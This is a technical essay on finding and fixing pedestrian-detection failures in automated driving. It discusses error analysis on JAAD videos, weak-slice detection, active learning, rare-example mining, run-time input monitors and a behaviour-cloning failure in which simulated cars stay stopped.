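The team looks for runs of wrong frames because two detectors with the same miss rate can behave very differently in a car. Imagine a detector that misses each pedestrian in 10% of frames, at random and independently from one frame to the next. The crossing paper's requirement allows one miss in five frames, so a five-frame window breaks the rule if it contains at least two misses. The probability of that is

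$$P(\text{at least 2 misses})=1-0.9^5-5\times 0.1\times 0.9^4\approx 8.1\%.$$

The probability that the detector misses the person in all five frames is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000.

A second detector might find nine pedestrians out of ten in every frame and never find the tenth. Its miss rate is also 10%. The rule barely distinguishes the two detectors, since the first breaks it in 8.1% of windows and the second in 10%, but their misses differ in length. At 30 images a second, the first detector typically loses a person for a thirtieth of a second, and the next component ignores changes that short. The second detector misses the tenth pedestrian in all five frames of every window that breaks the rule. Because it never reports that person, no tracking software can fill the gap.

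The difference also matters for data collection, because random misses give a data team no pattern to look for. When the detector misses a person for two seconds, something about the person or the scene is causing the failure, and an inspector may be able to identify it.

A long run of consecutive missed detections does not prove that the training data is at fault. Neighbouring frames, a thirtieth of a second apart, are almost identical, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one will probably miss them in the next, whatever the reason. A pedestrian who is too small or too well hidden for any detector to find will also be missed in frame after frame.

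The bars also mark frames, not people. If a frame contains ten pedestrians and the detector misses each of them independently 10% of the time, then about 65% of frames are wrong ($1-0.9^{10}$). A crowded street therefore looks mostly red even if the detector never loses anyone for long. Checking the five-frame rule requires following each person through the video. The workshop paper names this rule as the basis of its analysis but doesn't count the windows that break it.

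### Snow or camouflage?

Among the plaza videos, the one from a snowy day has the most errors. When the team watched it, they found that most of the errors came from two people who blended into their surroundings. One was at the entrance of the mall and the other was near the car, where the team warns that missing a person could lead to an accident. The team concluded that snow was not the main reason for the errors, but a manager who saw only a breakdown by weather would order more footage of snow.

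The crossing paper, which Gauerhof reprints in her dissertation, has a separate table of miss rates in snow. The figures below are LAMR in per cent. Those in brackets are the differences from the same detector's result on all images.

| Height in pixels | No occlusion | 25–75% occluded | More than 75% occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 39.30 (−7.48) | 47.01 (−7.11) | 55.89 (−6.29) |
| 75–100 | 13.78 (−6.44) | 19.08 (−9.83) | 27.65 (−8.84) |
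| 100–200 | 9.08 (+1.12) | 19.92 (+3.78) | 32.21 (+6.49) |
| 200–400 | 4.44 (−3.03) | 7.92 (−5.26) | 12.39 (−6.66) |
| 400–600 | no figure | 15.77 (−5.41) | 34.00 (+2.97) |

The detector does better in snow in 10 of the 14 cells, perhaps because dark winter clothes stand out against a white background. This fits the team's conclusion. In the row for 100–200 pixels, however, all three figures are worse in snow, and the reason isn't clear from the table. There are so few clips that missing one person throughout a video could shift a cell's figure. The snow was also only lying on the ground, so the table doesn't show how well the detector works in falling snow.

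The evidence for camouflage is weaker than the evidence against snow. It consists of two people, and the inspectors found the pattern by looking at errors, without a comparison group. Suppose the videos show 500 pedestrians, 400 of whom have low contrast with their background, and the detector misses 40 of those 400 and 10 of the other 100. Low-contrast pedestrians are then 40 of the 50 misses, but the detector misses 10% of each group, so contrast has made no difference. A data team needs the miss rate among camouflaged people, and an inspector cannot get it from the red segments alone, which show only the share of camouflaged people among the misses.

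The team could have checked this easily. Software can compare the brightness inside each labelled box with that of a strip around it, group the pedestrians by the difference, and calculate the miss rate for each group. Snow and camouflage might be connected, since a person in a pale coat blends into snow but not into asphalt.

### Finding weak slices automatically

Newer methods calculate miss rates for thousands of slices, each defined by a combination of features. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) present one such method, the Systematic Weakness Detector, in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They start from a list of features that safety experts consider relevant to the ODD, such as age, occlusion or clothing colour. Hardly any dataset has labels for these, so they use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text,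 to assign them. A search program then goes through the features singly and in pairs and ranks the slices by error rate and size. In most of their experiments, a slice counted as weak only if its error rate was at least 1.5 times the average.

CLIP makes mistakes, and these dilute the differences between slices. The researchers correct for this with a sample of 60 hand-checked images per attribute. Let $a$ be the share of images tagged with a feature that really have it, and $b$ the share of untagged images that really lack it. If the detector errs at a rate $e_1$ on tagged images and $e_0$ on untagged ones, its error rate on images that truly have the feature is

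$$e=\frac{b\,e_1-(1-a)\,e_0}{a+b-1}.$$

Suppose a team uses CLIP to tag pedestrians who wear dark clothes, and 60% of the tagged people actually do ($a=0.6$), while 95% of the untagged people don't ($b=0.95$). If the detector misses 30% of the tagged people and 11% of the rest, the corrected miss rate for people in dark clothes is about 44%. Without the correction, the team would estimate 30%, which is about a third too low.

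The formula assumes that CLIP's errors are independent of the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold. Earlier work they cite reports that CLIP labels pedestrians less well when the light is poor, the pose is complex or the person is largely hidden, and detectors also perform worse in these conditions. The correction is therefore probably least reliable for the slices that matter most for safe driving.

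The researchers tested the method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs already labelled for 40 attributes, so they could compare the results with those from correct labels. The network under test recognised a person in 94.44% of the pictures. Its worst slices all involved hats. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%, while CLIP's uncorrected labels gave 38% and the corrected calculation gave 61%. The method's top seven slices included the six worst true ones. A longer list of 60 included all the weak slices, along with some false alarms. Portraits are an easy case, though, because a face fills the picture and the hat is clearly visible.

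Other methods need no list of features. They group images that a network represents similarly and look for groups with many errors. In the same test, the worst group found by one of these methods, DOMINO, contained 64% of the network's errors. A group that broad is little help in deciding what to film. Unlike the Systematic Weakness Detector, however, these methods can find a weakness that no expert listed.

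*GH-ESD* (2025) describes a compromise for object detection. A program generates hypotheses about what the failures have in common, including relations between objects in the scene, and tests each one statistically. On a benchmark built for this task, precision among the top ten results rose from 0.63 to 0.73. About a quarter of those results were still wrong, so someone would have to check them before ordering data.

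Larger gains than these deserve suspicion. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) reports that risk-guided selection raised the discovery of critical failures from 34.0% with random sampling to 98.5%, but most of that gain comes from how the paper defines a critical failure. Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, scored 1,000 street images for risk, with weights for six conditions including night, glare, crowds, small pedestrians and people near vehicles, and selected the 200 images with the highest scores. An image counted as a critical failure only if the detector missed somebody and the image met at least one of the six conditions. Because 634 of the 1,000 images met none of them, a random sample could be expected to reach only about 36.6% even if the detector failed on every image.

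The overall miss rates are also odd, since the detector missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random sample but only 87.3% in the supposedly harder one. One likely reason is that three of the conditions depend on the detector's own output. An image counts as containing small pedestrians, a crowd or a person near a vehicle only if the detector found somebody there, so an image in which it missed everyone could easily score zero. Hüger warns that such tags may share the detector's failures. His other proposal, to state next to each result how well the test set covers each slice, doesn't have this problem. It would show, for example, that only 0.2% of his images were taken in low light.

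### Does a reliable network mean suitable data?

None of this shows that the proposed remedies work. Gauerhof and colleagues recommend adding data for eight of the ten categories, then repeating the analysis and adjustment until the detector is reliable enough. However, they report no retraining, so there are no later results to compare with the original ones.

A proper trial would have compared two retrained detectors, one trained with extra images of camouflaged pedestrians and one with the same number of extra images chosen at random. Without the second detector, any improvement might be due to having more data of any kind. Both detectors would also need to be tested on new people in new places.

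The stopping rule treats data as balanced once the network is reliable in all relevant circumstances. This gives a team something to measure in place of the vague RQ17, but the reasoning becomes circular if the test data has the same gaps as the training data. All eight test videos come from JAAD, which lacks people with disabilities. A detector that could not recognise a person in a wheelchair would produce no red frames because of that failure, and the team would stop collecting data and declare it balanced.

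The phrase "all relevant circumstances" can fairly be read as already excluding such a test set. But then somebody has to list the circumstances and find test images for each, which brings back the written requirements, this time for the test data. This is easier than specifying training data, because a team can use ordinary statistics to work out how many wheelchair users it needs to measure a miss rate, but not how many a network needs for training. The team would use the list to look for errors, then add training images for the circumstances where it found them.

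Even with a complete test set, a detector's reliability is only indirect evidence that its training data is suitable. SMIRK's detector, for instance, coped with children although its training data contained none. A network can also fail on content that its training data covers well, because a pedestrian 50 pixels tall and mostly hidden behind a van provides little visual information. More images of such people may help somewhat, but a better camera might help more.

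Repeating the loop also makes the test set less reliable. If engineers move the failed clips into the training data, success on those clips no longer shows that the network can handle similar scenes elsewhere. It may have learned only what the entrance of that mall looks like. Keeping the clips out of training only partly solves the problem, because the team still chooses new data to pass the same eight videos. Suppose an inadequate detector has a 5% chance of passing by luck in each round, and the rounds are independent. The chance that it passes at least once in 20 rounds is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real rounds are not independent, because the videos stay the same, but a team that keeps trying until it passes should still not treat the pass as proof that the detector is adequate.

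The usual solution is to look for errors in one data set and keep another untouched for the final test, with different people and streets in each. This reduces the already scarce training data for rare events. If a team has recorded only four cases of a child running out between parked cars, each case it keeps for the final test leaves one fewer for training.

Two recent projects on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into a driving plan, handle the problem differently. *RefineDrive* (2026) searches the training scenarios for failures. It simulates each path the model plans, keeps the cases where the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, corrects them and trains on the corrections. This method does not need the test scenarios, but it can only find failures in situations already recorded.

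Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, create the missing situations by inserting road users, such as a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstacle, into reconstructions of real scenes. They then check whether the model behaves as required. After each round, they test the model again and generate more data for the conditions in which it still fails. They also compare the model's plans in an occluded-pedestrian scenario with its plans in a paired control scenario. This check is valuable because a model trained on many hidden pedestrians might learn to brake for every parked van. However, the process covers only the tasks the researchers chose, which were hidden pedestrians and intersections with stop signs.

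Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, concentrate on the test data. They borrow a principle from software testing, that a good test is likely to reveal a defect. Engineers choose a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of weather and lighting the test set covers, and add images until the measure reaches a target. They then run the network on the new images, and if it performs worse than before, the images were worth adding. Afterwards they move on to another measure. In trials with stop signs and railway tracks, performance fell on the enlarged test sets.

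This makes a test set less likely to share unnoticed gaps with the training data. But a test set that engineers have filled with difficult images no longer shows how often the network fails in ordinary traffic, so a safety case would need a second, representative set to measure that. Sahu and Carlan accept that much of the input space will remain untested, and recommend a run-time monitor for the untested part.

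### Monitoring inputs that nobody collected

Gauerhof and colleagues reach the same conclusion after an experiment in which they pasted boxes at random positions into the test images. Some boxes were plain grey and others were filled with white noise, and they did not necessarily cover a pedestrian. A noisy box might represent a poster or a T-shirt with a busy print.

| | No box | Grey box | Noisy box |
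|---|---|---|---|
| LAMR for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels | 29.03% | 35.49% | 97.95% |

(The text of the paper says that the grey box lowers the LAMR. The figures show that it raises it, and the authors probably meant that performance falls.)

Some increase is expected because a box sometimes hides a person, but according to the authors, the noise in the noisy box also seems to spread through the network and disturb detections all over the image. Confident false detections may also contribute. LAMR holds the rate of false positives fixed, so if such detections occurred in nearly every image, they would push the threshold up until hardly any real pedestrian passed it. The LAMR would then approach 100% even if the network still responded to the people. The authors do not report misses and false positives separately, so the cause remains open. This matters because braking for a poster and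 failing to detect people near one require different safeguards.

The team suggests adding such images to the training data but expects that it will never think of every case. For the cases it misses, it uses FACER (feature activation consistency checker), which two team members had developed for image classifiers. FACER examines the detector's response to an image rather than the image itself. Each layer of the detector produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the image a certain pattern occurs. FACER adds up the numbers in each map, which reduces the output of 27 layers to a list of 2,966 values. It rescales each value using its average and spread on normal images, then passes the list to a small network that classifies the input as normal or anomalous. The detector does not need to be retrained.

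FACER needs examples of anomalies to learn from. The team made them by altering images in six ways, including blur, pixelation and changes in contrast and brightness, at five levels of severity. Training on the mildest level worked best. Success is measured by the AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen anomalous image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

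FACER scored 1.00 on JAAD images with grey boxes and 0.90 on images from Cityscapes, a dataset of German streets. It also recognised most kinds of alteration that the team had left out of its training, but not changes in brightness. The team attributes this to the wide range of brightness in JAAD itself, where a dark image, strongly brightened, can still be darker than a normal one taken in sunshine. In the original tests with image classifiers, the AUROC was at least 0.997 when brightness was among the training anomalies and between 0.64 and 0.73 when it was not. This dependence on the training examples is a serious weakness in a monitor for unforeseen conditions, and cars do meet sudden changes in brightness, such as glare at the end of a tunnel.

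The scores also show only how well FACER separates JAAD from other images. Nobody checked whether it raises the alarm when the detector misses a pedestrian, which matters more for a car. The only published score for boxes is for the grey ones, which do moderate harm, and there is none for the noisy ones, which ruin the detector. The Cityscapes result counts as a success because the images are unfamiliar, but they show ordinary city streets, where a pedestrian detector ought to work. A car with this monitor might raise the alarm all over a new city. Even a false alarm in 1% of frames would mean 18 alarms a minute at 30 frames a second. The camouflaged pedestrians appear in normal JAAD images, and nothing about those images should trigger FACER. The paper leaves the question of what the car should do after an alarm to later work.

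*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from a perception component's actual errors. The researchers record the conditions of each image, such as the weather, type of street, time of day and contrast, and whether the component made a mistake. Their program groups similar conditions around a typical example, such as a city street by day in clear weather with a contrast of 0.67, and learns a readable rule for each group that predicts whether perception will be reliable. Developers can use the rules to decide where the car may drive, and the car can use them to recognise when its camera-based perception is likely to be unreliable. The researchers report that, on their driving data, the monitor prevented more hazardous situations than other recent monitors while still allowing the car to perform its driving task.

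Each group also has an error rate and a margin for sampling error, which are closer to what a safety case needs than an AUROC is. If a group has 400 images and the component makes a mistake in 2% of them, the usual 95% margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the developers should allow for an error rate of up to 3.4%. An unreliable group can also help developers decide what data to collect next. But the rules can only refer to conditions that somebody measures, and a contrast value for the whole image would not reveal one person in a dark coat in front of a dark doorway.

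## Letting the network choose what to label: NVIDIA's night-time experiment

An error analysis like the one on JAAD only works on labelled images, because it counts the labelled pedestrians that the network missed. Test cars record far more images than a development team can afford to label, so the team has to choose which ones to label before it knows what errors the network makes on them. Active learning bases this choice on the current network's outputs. It usually selects the images the network is most uncertain about, on the theory that training on these improves the network most.

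Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, applied the method to a pool of two million night-time images at the chip maker NVIDIA. They retrained the detector on the images the method selected and, separately, on the same number of images chosen by human experts, then compared the results. The JAAD study had not included retraining.

### How the software ranks unlabelled images

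NVIDIA's detector outputs a probability map for each class. Each position in the map corresponds to a patch of the image, and its value is the probability that an object of that class, such as a person, is centred on that patch. The selection then takes five steps.

1. Engineers train several networks of the same design, independently of each other, on the images that already have labels. Together these networks form an ensemble.
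2. Every network in the ensemble processes every unlabelled image, and software condenses their outputs into one score per image.
3. The software selects a batch of images, either those with the highest scores or a mixture that also has to be varied.
4. People label the batch.
5. Engineers add the batch to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2 with the new networks.

The team tried several scores. One of them, mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree. It starts from the entropy of a single probability $p$,

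$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the network is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 at $p=0.5$. (The paper prints the formula without the minus signs, which would make every entropy negative.) If network $e$ out of $E$ networks gives the probability $p_e$, and $\bar p$ is the average, the score at that position is

$$MI=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}H(p_e).$$

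This is the uncertainty of the whole ensemble minus the average uncertainty of its members, which leaves only the part due to their disagreement.

In a hypothetical example, an ensemble of eight networks scores two images. The first shows a blurred shape beside a parked car, and all eight networks give it a probability of 0.5 of being a person. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1, but each network also has an entropy of 1, so the score is $1-1=0$. The second shows a person pushing a bicycle without lights. Four networks give a probability of 0.9 and four give 0.1. The average and its entropy are the same as before, but each network has an entropy of only 0.469, so the score is $1-0.469=0.531$. A score that used only the entropy of the average would rank the images equally. Mutual information ranks the second image higher because a label can settle a disagreement between networks, but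 is less likely to help if they all give the same uncertain prediction.

The team combined the scores from an image's many positions into one by taking either the average or the maximum. The average favours crowded streets over an image with one doubtful figure, which is a drawback when that figure is alone on an unlit road. The maximum avoids this problem, but a single odd patch of pixels can decide whether people label the image.

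To compare the scores, the team used a research collection of 847,000 labelled images and treated most of them as unlabelled. It measured the detectors by average precision (AP), which is the share of detections that are correct, averaged as the confidence threshold falls and the detector finds more of the real objects. A perfect detector has an AP of 100%. After adding 200,000 images to an initial 100,000, the team measured an overall AP of 75.30% when it chose them by the maximum of mutual information and 73.36% when it chose them at random. But the high-scoring images also contained more objects. Labelling them took 4.77 million boxes, against 3.70 million for the random images, so part of the gain may come from having more labels.

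Video poses another problem, because neighbouring frames get similar scores. The images with the highest scores could include thirty near-copies of the same cyclist. To prevent this, software can represent each image $x$ as a list of numbers taken from inside a network, so that similar images have similar lists. One of the methods the team tested, core-set selection, then adds images one at a time. It always takes the image with the largest value of

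$$s(x)\times\min_{c\in C}d(x,c),$$

where $s(x)$ is the uncertainty score, $C$ is the set of images already selected and $d$ is the distance between two lists. A near-copy of a selected image gets a value close to zero however uncertain the networks are about it. With batches of 10,000 images, AP was 69.70% for random selection, 70.38% for the highest scores and 71.33% for the best method that also required variety. Two of the ten variants that required variety did worse than the highest scores alone, so the details matter.

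### The network's choice against the experts'

For the night-time experiment, the reference detector had been trained on about 850,000 images, few of which showed people or bicycles at night. The team built a pool of two million images by searching the metadata of ordinary recordings for night drives. Eight networks scored the pool, and the software selected the 19,000 images with the highest scores, slightly under 1% of the pool, alternating between the scores for people and for bicycles. As described, this selection had no separate step to enforce variety. Human experts also selected 19,000 images, first by metadata and then by eye, looking for those most likely to improve the detector.

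The team set aside a tenth of each selection, about 1,900 images, for testing and trained on the rest together with the original data. It did this three times with different splits. The figures below are gains in AP over the reference detector. Haussmann and colleagues give them as percentages but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points.

| | Trained on the experts' selection | Trained on the network's selection |
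|---|---|---|
| **Both sets of test images** | | |
| People | +0.74 | +3.28 |
| Bicycles | +1.36 | +5.94 |
| Cars | +0.62 | +1.07 |
| **The experts' test images only** | | |
| People | +1.28 | +1.35 |
| Bicycles | +2.28 | +3.18 |
| Cars | +0.58 | +0.28 |

In their text, the researchers give the experts' gain for people as 1.1%, rather than the 0.74% in the table, and conclude that active learning tripled the improvement. NVIDIA's blog post *What Is Active Learning?* repeats this factor of 3 for pedestrians and gives 4.4 for bicycles. The figures in the table give a factor of about 4.4 for both. It is unclear which figure for people is correct.

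Either factor favors the network's selection, since half of the test images come from that selection and resemble its training images. On the experts' test images, the network's lead for pedestrians shrinks to 0.07, which could easily be chance. The team repeated the training three times but did not publish the spread. The test on the experts' images may be biased the other way. The experts often picked consecutive frames from a single video, and the team does not report keeping each video entirely in either the training or the test set. If it didn't, near-copies of the experts' training images ended up in the test. Overall, the software seems to have done at least as well as the experts for pedestrians and probably better for bicycles. Annotators spent the same time on both selections to within 5%, although the network's contained around 12% more objects.

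The experiment did not include a random selection for comparison. Haussmann and colleagues expected the experts to do better than chance, but they did not measure how much either selection gained over 19,000 night-time images drawn at random from the same pool. A random sample would also have provided a test set of ordinary night driving. All the night-time test images were selected by the software or the experts as especially useful, so the results cannot show how often the detector misses people on a normal night. The team did test detection of people and bicycles in the dark, which is relevant to safety, but did not break down the results by distance, clothing or occlusion.

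People also did more of the work than the term "active learning" implies. They decided that the detector needed night-time images, chose the two classes and searched the metadata. The networks only ranked images within a subset of the data where people had already identified the detector as weak.

On the original test set, both retrained detectors performed about as well as the reference detector. A team that used only that test set would have had no reason to examine this slice and would have thought both selections a waste of money. Haussmann and colleagues conclude that the test set does not cover all real conditions. Its images apparently had the same gap as the training images.

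### When more labels made the detector worse

In another experiment on NVIDIA's research collection, the team started with 100,000 random images and added the 200,000 highest-scoring remaining images in each of three rounds, retraining after each round. The AP for people was 72.5% with 300,000 images, 70.0% with 500,000, 69.1% with 700,000 and 69.2% with the entire collection. Adding more than half a million labelled images to the first 300,000 therefore made the detector worse at finding people, which matters for the meaning of under-sampling.

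Each round took the images with the highest scores, which left easier images for later rounds. These probably diluted the informative ones. In another version of the experiment, the software could select images that were already in the training data, and the detector then trained on them more often. After three rounds, this version had used only 402,000 different images, but it reached an AP of 74.7% for people and 65.3% for bicycles, compared with 55.6% for bicycles with the entire collection.

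The larger training sets still contained all the images of pedestrians. If dilution is the explanation, counting examples is not enough to tell whether a dataset under-samples some content, because the content's share of the dataset and how often the training procedure uses it also matter. A dataset could therefore meet a requirement for at least $n$ images of every scenario and still under-sample some of them.

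### Rare objects and hard objects

A network can be uncertain about a cyclist towing a trailer because its training data contains few examples, or about a figure behind a hedge because most of the figure is hidden. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) at the robotaxi company Waymo call objects like the cyclist rare and those like the figure hard. They argue that new labels help with rare objects but are largely wasted on hard ones, because the sensor has not captured enough information.

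They tested this with a lidar detector on the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. The detector started with labels for a tenth of the training data. Each method could then choose 1,268 more vehicles for people to label, about 3% of the vehicles still unlabelled, and the detector labelled the rest. Vehicles longer than seven metres, fewer than 4% of the total, represented rare objects. The results come from Jiang and colleagues' tables, with AP converted to per cent.

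| How the method chose vehicles | Share of large vehicles | AP, large vehicles | AP, regular vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.60% | 35.5 | 88.1 |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.72% | 35.3 | 87.9 |
| The detector's known errors | not given | 34.1 | 87.5 |
| Disagreement, leaving out hard objects | 24.61% | 47.8 | 89.3 |
| Rareness | 30.60% | 48.3 | 88.8 |
| Largest predicted boxes | not given | 49.8 | 87.1 |

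Selecting by disagreement yielded about 174 large vehicles, compared with 33 for random selection, but the retrained detector was no better at detecting large vehicles. The fourth method differed only in excluding hard cases, which were vehicles at least 50 metres away or with 200 or fewer lidar points. With this change, the AP for large vehicles rose by more than twelve points. In principle, mutual information should discount ambiguous objects, like any measure of disagreement, but in practice detectors apparently also disagree about objects that none of them can recognise.

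To measure rareness directly, the researchers reduced the detector's internal values for each object to ten numbers. They then trained a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how densely the known objects are packed around any point in this ten-dimensional space. An object's rareness is $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the estimated density, so an object with few similar neighbours scores high. Some of the rarest "vehicles" were wrongly labelled boxes, so the same search can also uncover labelling errors.

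For the row on known errors, the researchers used the true labels to find the vehicles that the detector had got most wrong. Selecting these gave worse results than random selection for both large and regular vehicles. This doesn't refute the manual error analysis of JAAD, whose inspectors looked for what the errors had in common and could have ignored people whom no detector would find. It does show that a ranking of individual errors is a poor guide to which data to collect. NVIDIA got its best results from the most uncertain images, but it added 200,000 images at a time, and a team that can afford only 1,268 labels loses more from each one it wastes.

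Rareness worked best together with the filter for hard objects and a more powerful automatic labeller for everything that people did not label. This combination achieved an AP of 57.1% for large vehicles, compared with 41.9% for the powerful labeller without any newly selected vehicles and 60.2% with human labels for the entire dataset. AP for regular vehicles barely changed, from 91.0% to 90.9%.

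The results for rare pedestrians, which appear only in the supplement, are poor. After people had labelled another tenth of the remaining pedestrians, the AP for the rarest 5% was 3.8% with random selection and 6.0% with the combined method. With every pedestrian labelled, it was still only 11.1%, so many of these pedestrians are probably hard to detect or mislabelled as well as rare. The test also used a flow model to define rarity, which favours a method that selects by the same measure. Jiang and colleagues do not describe the pedestrians classed as rare.

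The distinction between rare and hard also does not show which failures are dangerous. The filter excluded pedestrians who were 50 metres or more away or had ten or fewer lidar points. This may be a good use of a labelling budget, but a pedestrian almost entirely hidden by a van may be about to step into the road. If more labels cannot help detect such pedestrians, the car needs another safeguard, such as driving more slowly beside parked vans.

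### Pedestrians whom no network reports

An under-sampled pedestrian may cause no uncertainty. Suppose all eight networks give a wheelchair user a probability of 0.02 of being a person. The entropy of the average is 0.14, the average entropy is also 0.14, and the mutual information is zero, the same as for an empty road. The networks trained on the same images, so they could easily share the same blind spot. Waymo's measure of disagreement treats a missed object as a score of zero, so an object that all five detectors miss has no variance either. Its measure of rareness needs a predicted box, so it can't score a missed object.

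Such a person can still get into the training data by luck. If the networks disagree about a lamppost in the same image, the image may go to the annotators, who will also mark the wheelchair user. A more dependable search needs a source of information that differs from the detector. Motional's *technically speaking scenario mining* describes how the driverless-car company compares the detector in the car with a labelling system that processes the recordings afterwards. Objects that only the labelling system has found go into a special training set. The labelling system can find them because it can also use later frames, and a person who is a smudge in one frame may be clear two seconds later.

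Another possible source is a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly from the robotaxi company Cruise, used such a model to describe each image and reduced the description to keywords. The software counts how often each keyword occurs in the whole collection and, for driving scenes, ranks each image by its least common keyword. If "road" occurs 100,000 times, "car" 90,000 times and "wheelchair" 40 times, an image with all three ranks near the top, even if the detector missed everyone in it.

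On a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this ranking found considerably more images from the rarest categories than an entropy score did. The keyword scores were almost unrelated to the uncertainty scores, while two kinds of uncertainty score largely agreed. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend combining keyword and uncertainty scores, and report improvements of 10% to 50% over the usual methods on several benchmarks, including the Waymo Open Dataset. Finding rare categories of photographs does not prove that the ranking can find rare kinds of pedestrian, because the description may omit a small figure in the dark, which would then have no keyword.

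### Searching by rule and by description

Tesla relied on rules written by its engineers. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, described the system at a conference in June 2021. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the cars in Tesla's fleet ran 221 triggers to detect situations that might be worth adding to the training data. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) gives inconsistent detections as one example. A new network first runs in "shadow mode", making predictions without controlling the car. NVIDIA, which supplied the processors for Tesla's training computer, put the resulting collection at roughly a million ten-second clips.

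*How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (phucnsp, 2020), a blogger's notes on an earlier account, describes how engineers teach a network to recognise caution lights. They label a first set of images, write tests and train the network. As long as a test fails, they send the fleet a trigger to find similar scenes, label what comes back and retrain. According to the notes, accuracy rose from about 40% to 99% through such cycles. The engineers kept adding to the test set, so the two figures may not come from the same test. The figures also don't measure how well the network detects pedestrians or how retraining affected other classes.

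Triggers can find a scene that occurs once in a million kilometres, but only if somebody has thought of it. Written data requirements have the same limit, though a trigger also fetches the images. Writing a rule for every situation is laborious, and recent research replaces the rules with ordinary sentences. *SMc2f* (2026) describes one such system for searching driving logs and lists pedestrians who cross against the signal among the rare scenes worth finding.

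*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) describes another. A language model turns the engineer's sentence into a short program, which searches the recorded paths of vehicles and pedestrians for matching moments. Because words such as "passing" and "overtaking" can imply different conditions, the system also summarises what the program found and uses the summary to correct the program. The recorded paths come from a perception system and contain gaps, so searching them alone could not find a pedestrian the system never detected. AutoMine adds functions that examine the images with a vision-language model, which might find some of these pedestrians.

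Both systems retrieve scenes. Even perfect retrieval would not show whether a detector trained on those scenes misses fewer pedestrians, or whether it gets worse at detecting anything else. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) is closer to training. Its method looks for unusual objects and selects scenes with specific rare objects for annotators to label. The paper counts pedestrians, like cars, among the objects that datasets already represent well, which is true of pedestrians as a class but not necessarily of wheelchair users.

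### What targeted retraining does to other classes

*AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole cycle and measured the side effects. A vision-language model describes images, and if a description includes a kind of object that the detector doesn't report, the software searches the unlabelled pool for more images of it. Other pretrained models then draw and label the boxes, and the detector trains on the result. For the final check, a language model writes descriptions of varied scenes, and people inspect the detector's output on matching images.

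The new classes included cyclists and motorcyclists, who are vulnerable road users. The average AP on new classes was 12.0%, against 9.7% for OWL-v2, an existing detector that can search for any object named in words. This is progress for a method without human labels, but an AP of 12% is too low for driving. On the classes that the detector could already detect, AP fell by 3.3 points.

The loss would have been far greater if Liang and colleagues had not also added automatic labels for the known classes. If the software retrieves images of motorcyclists and labels only the motorcyclists, every car in those images is left unlabelled. Without the automatic labels, such omissions reduced the AP on known classes to only 1.58%.

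NVIDIA avoided this because its annotators labelled the cars in the new night-time images too, and the AP for cars rose slightly in both tests. Smaller losses are still possible with complete labels. In NVIDIA's research collection, the detector with the best results for people and bicycles had an AP of 91.9% for cars, compared with 92.3% for the detector trained on everything. At Waymo, choosing the vehicles with the largest predicted boxes gave better results than random selection on large vehicles, but results one point lower on regular ones.

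Losses of this size may be acceptable in exchange for detecting more cyclists at night. To measure them, a team has to repeat its tests for every class and slice after each retraining, including those it was not trying to improve.

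## More data and an unintended correlation: the driving network that stayed stopped

Half a million extra images made a detector at NVIDIA worse at finding people. Extra data can also fail to help because it repeats an unintended correlation. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) studied networks that learned to drive in a simulator by imitating recorded driving, a method called behaviour cloning. Some of the simulated cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and never moved again.

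Each network receives a camera image, the car's current speed and a command such as "turn left at the next junction", and outputs the controls directly, without detecting objects. The experiment therefore cannot show how many pedestrians a network missed. It is still relevant to perception because it shows how a network learns a correlation in training, and a detector that mistakes trees and statues for pedestrians may have learned to do so in a similar way.

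### Why the car stays where it is

The recordings came from a program that drove around CARLA, an open-source simulator, and knew the exact position of everything in it. The simulator saved ten frames a second. Suppose the car waits 20 seconds at a red light. Of the 200 frames, 199 show a stationary car that remains stationary, and one shows it moving off. A network that ignored the light and never accelerated from a standstill would be right in 99.5% of these frames. With $w$ waiting frames and $m$ moving-off frames, the share of stationary frames in which the car accelerates is

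$$P(\text{accelerate}\mid v=0)=\frac{m}{w+m}=\frac{km}{kw+km}.$$

The team gets the second fraction by recording $k$ times as much of the same kind of driving. Ten such stops give 1,990 waiting frames and ten moving-off frames, so the shortcut is still right for 99.5% of frames.

On recorded data, the shortcut causes almost no error because the recorded driver decides when to go. When the network drives, its own output determines its next speed input. Once the car has stopped, the speed input is zero, so the network doesn't accelerate and the input is still zero a tenth of a second later.

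This correlation fits the definition awkwardly because speed is relevant to the task. Codevilla and colleagues point out that without speed information, a network cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. The mistake is to treat being stopped as a reason to stay stopped. Someone checking the dataset for irrelevant content would probably miss the problem, because every frame shows correct driving.

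### Ten hours against a hundred

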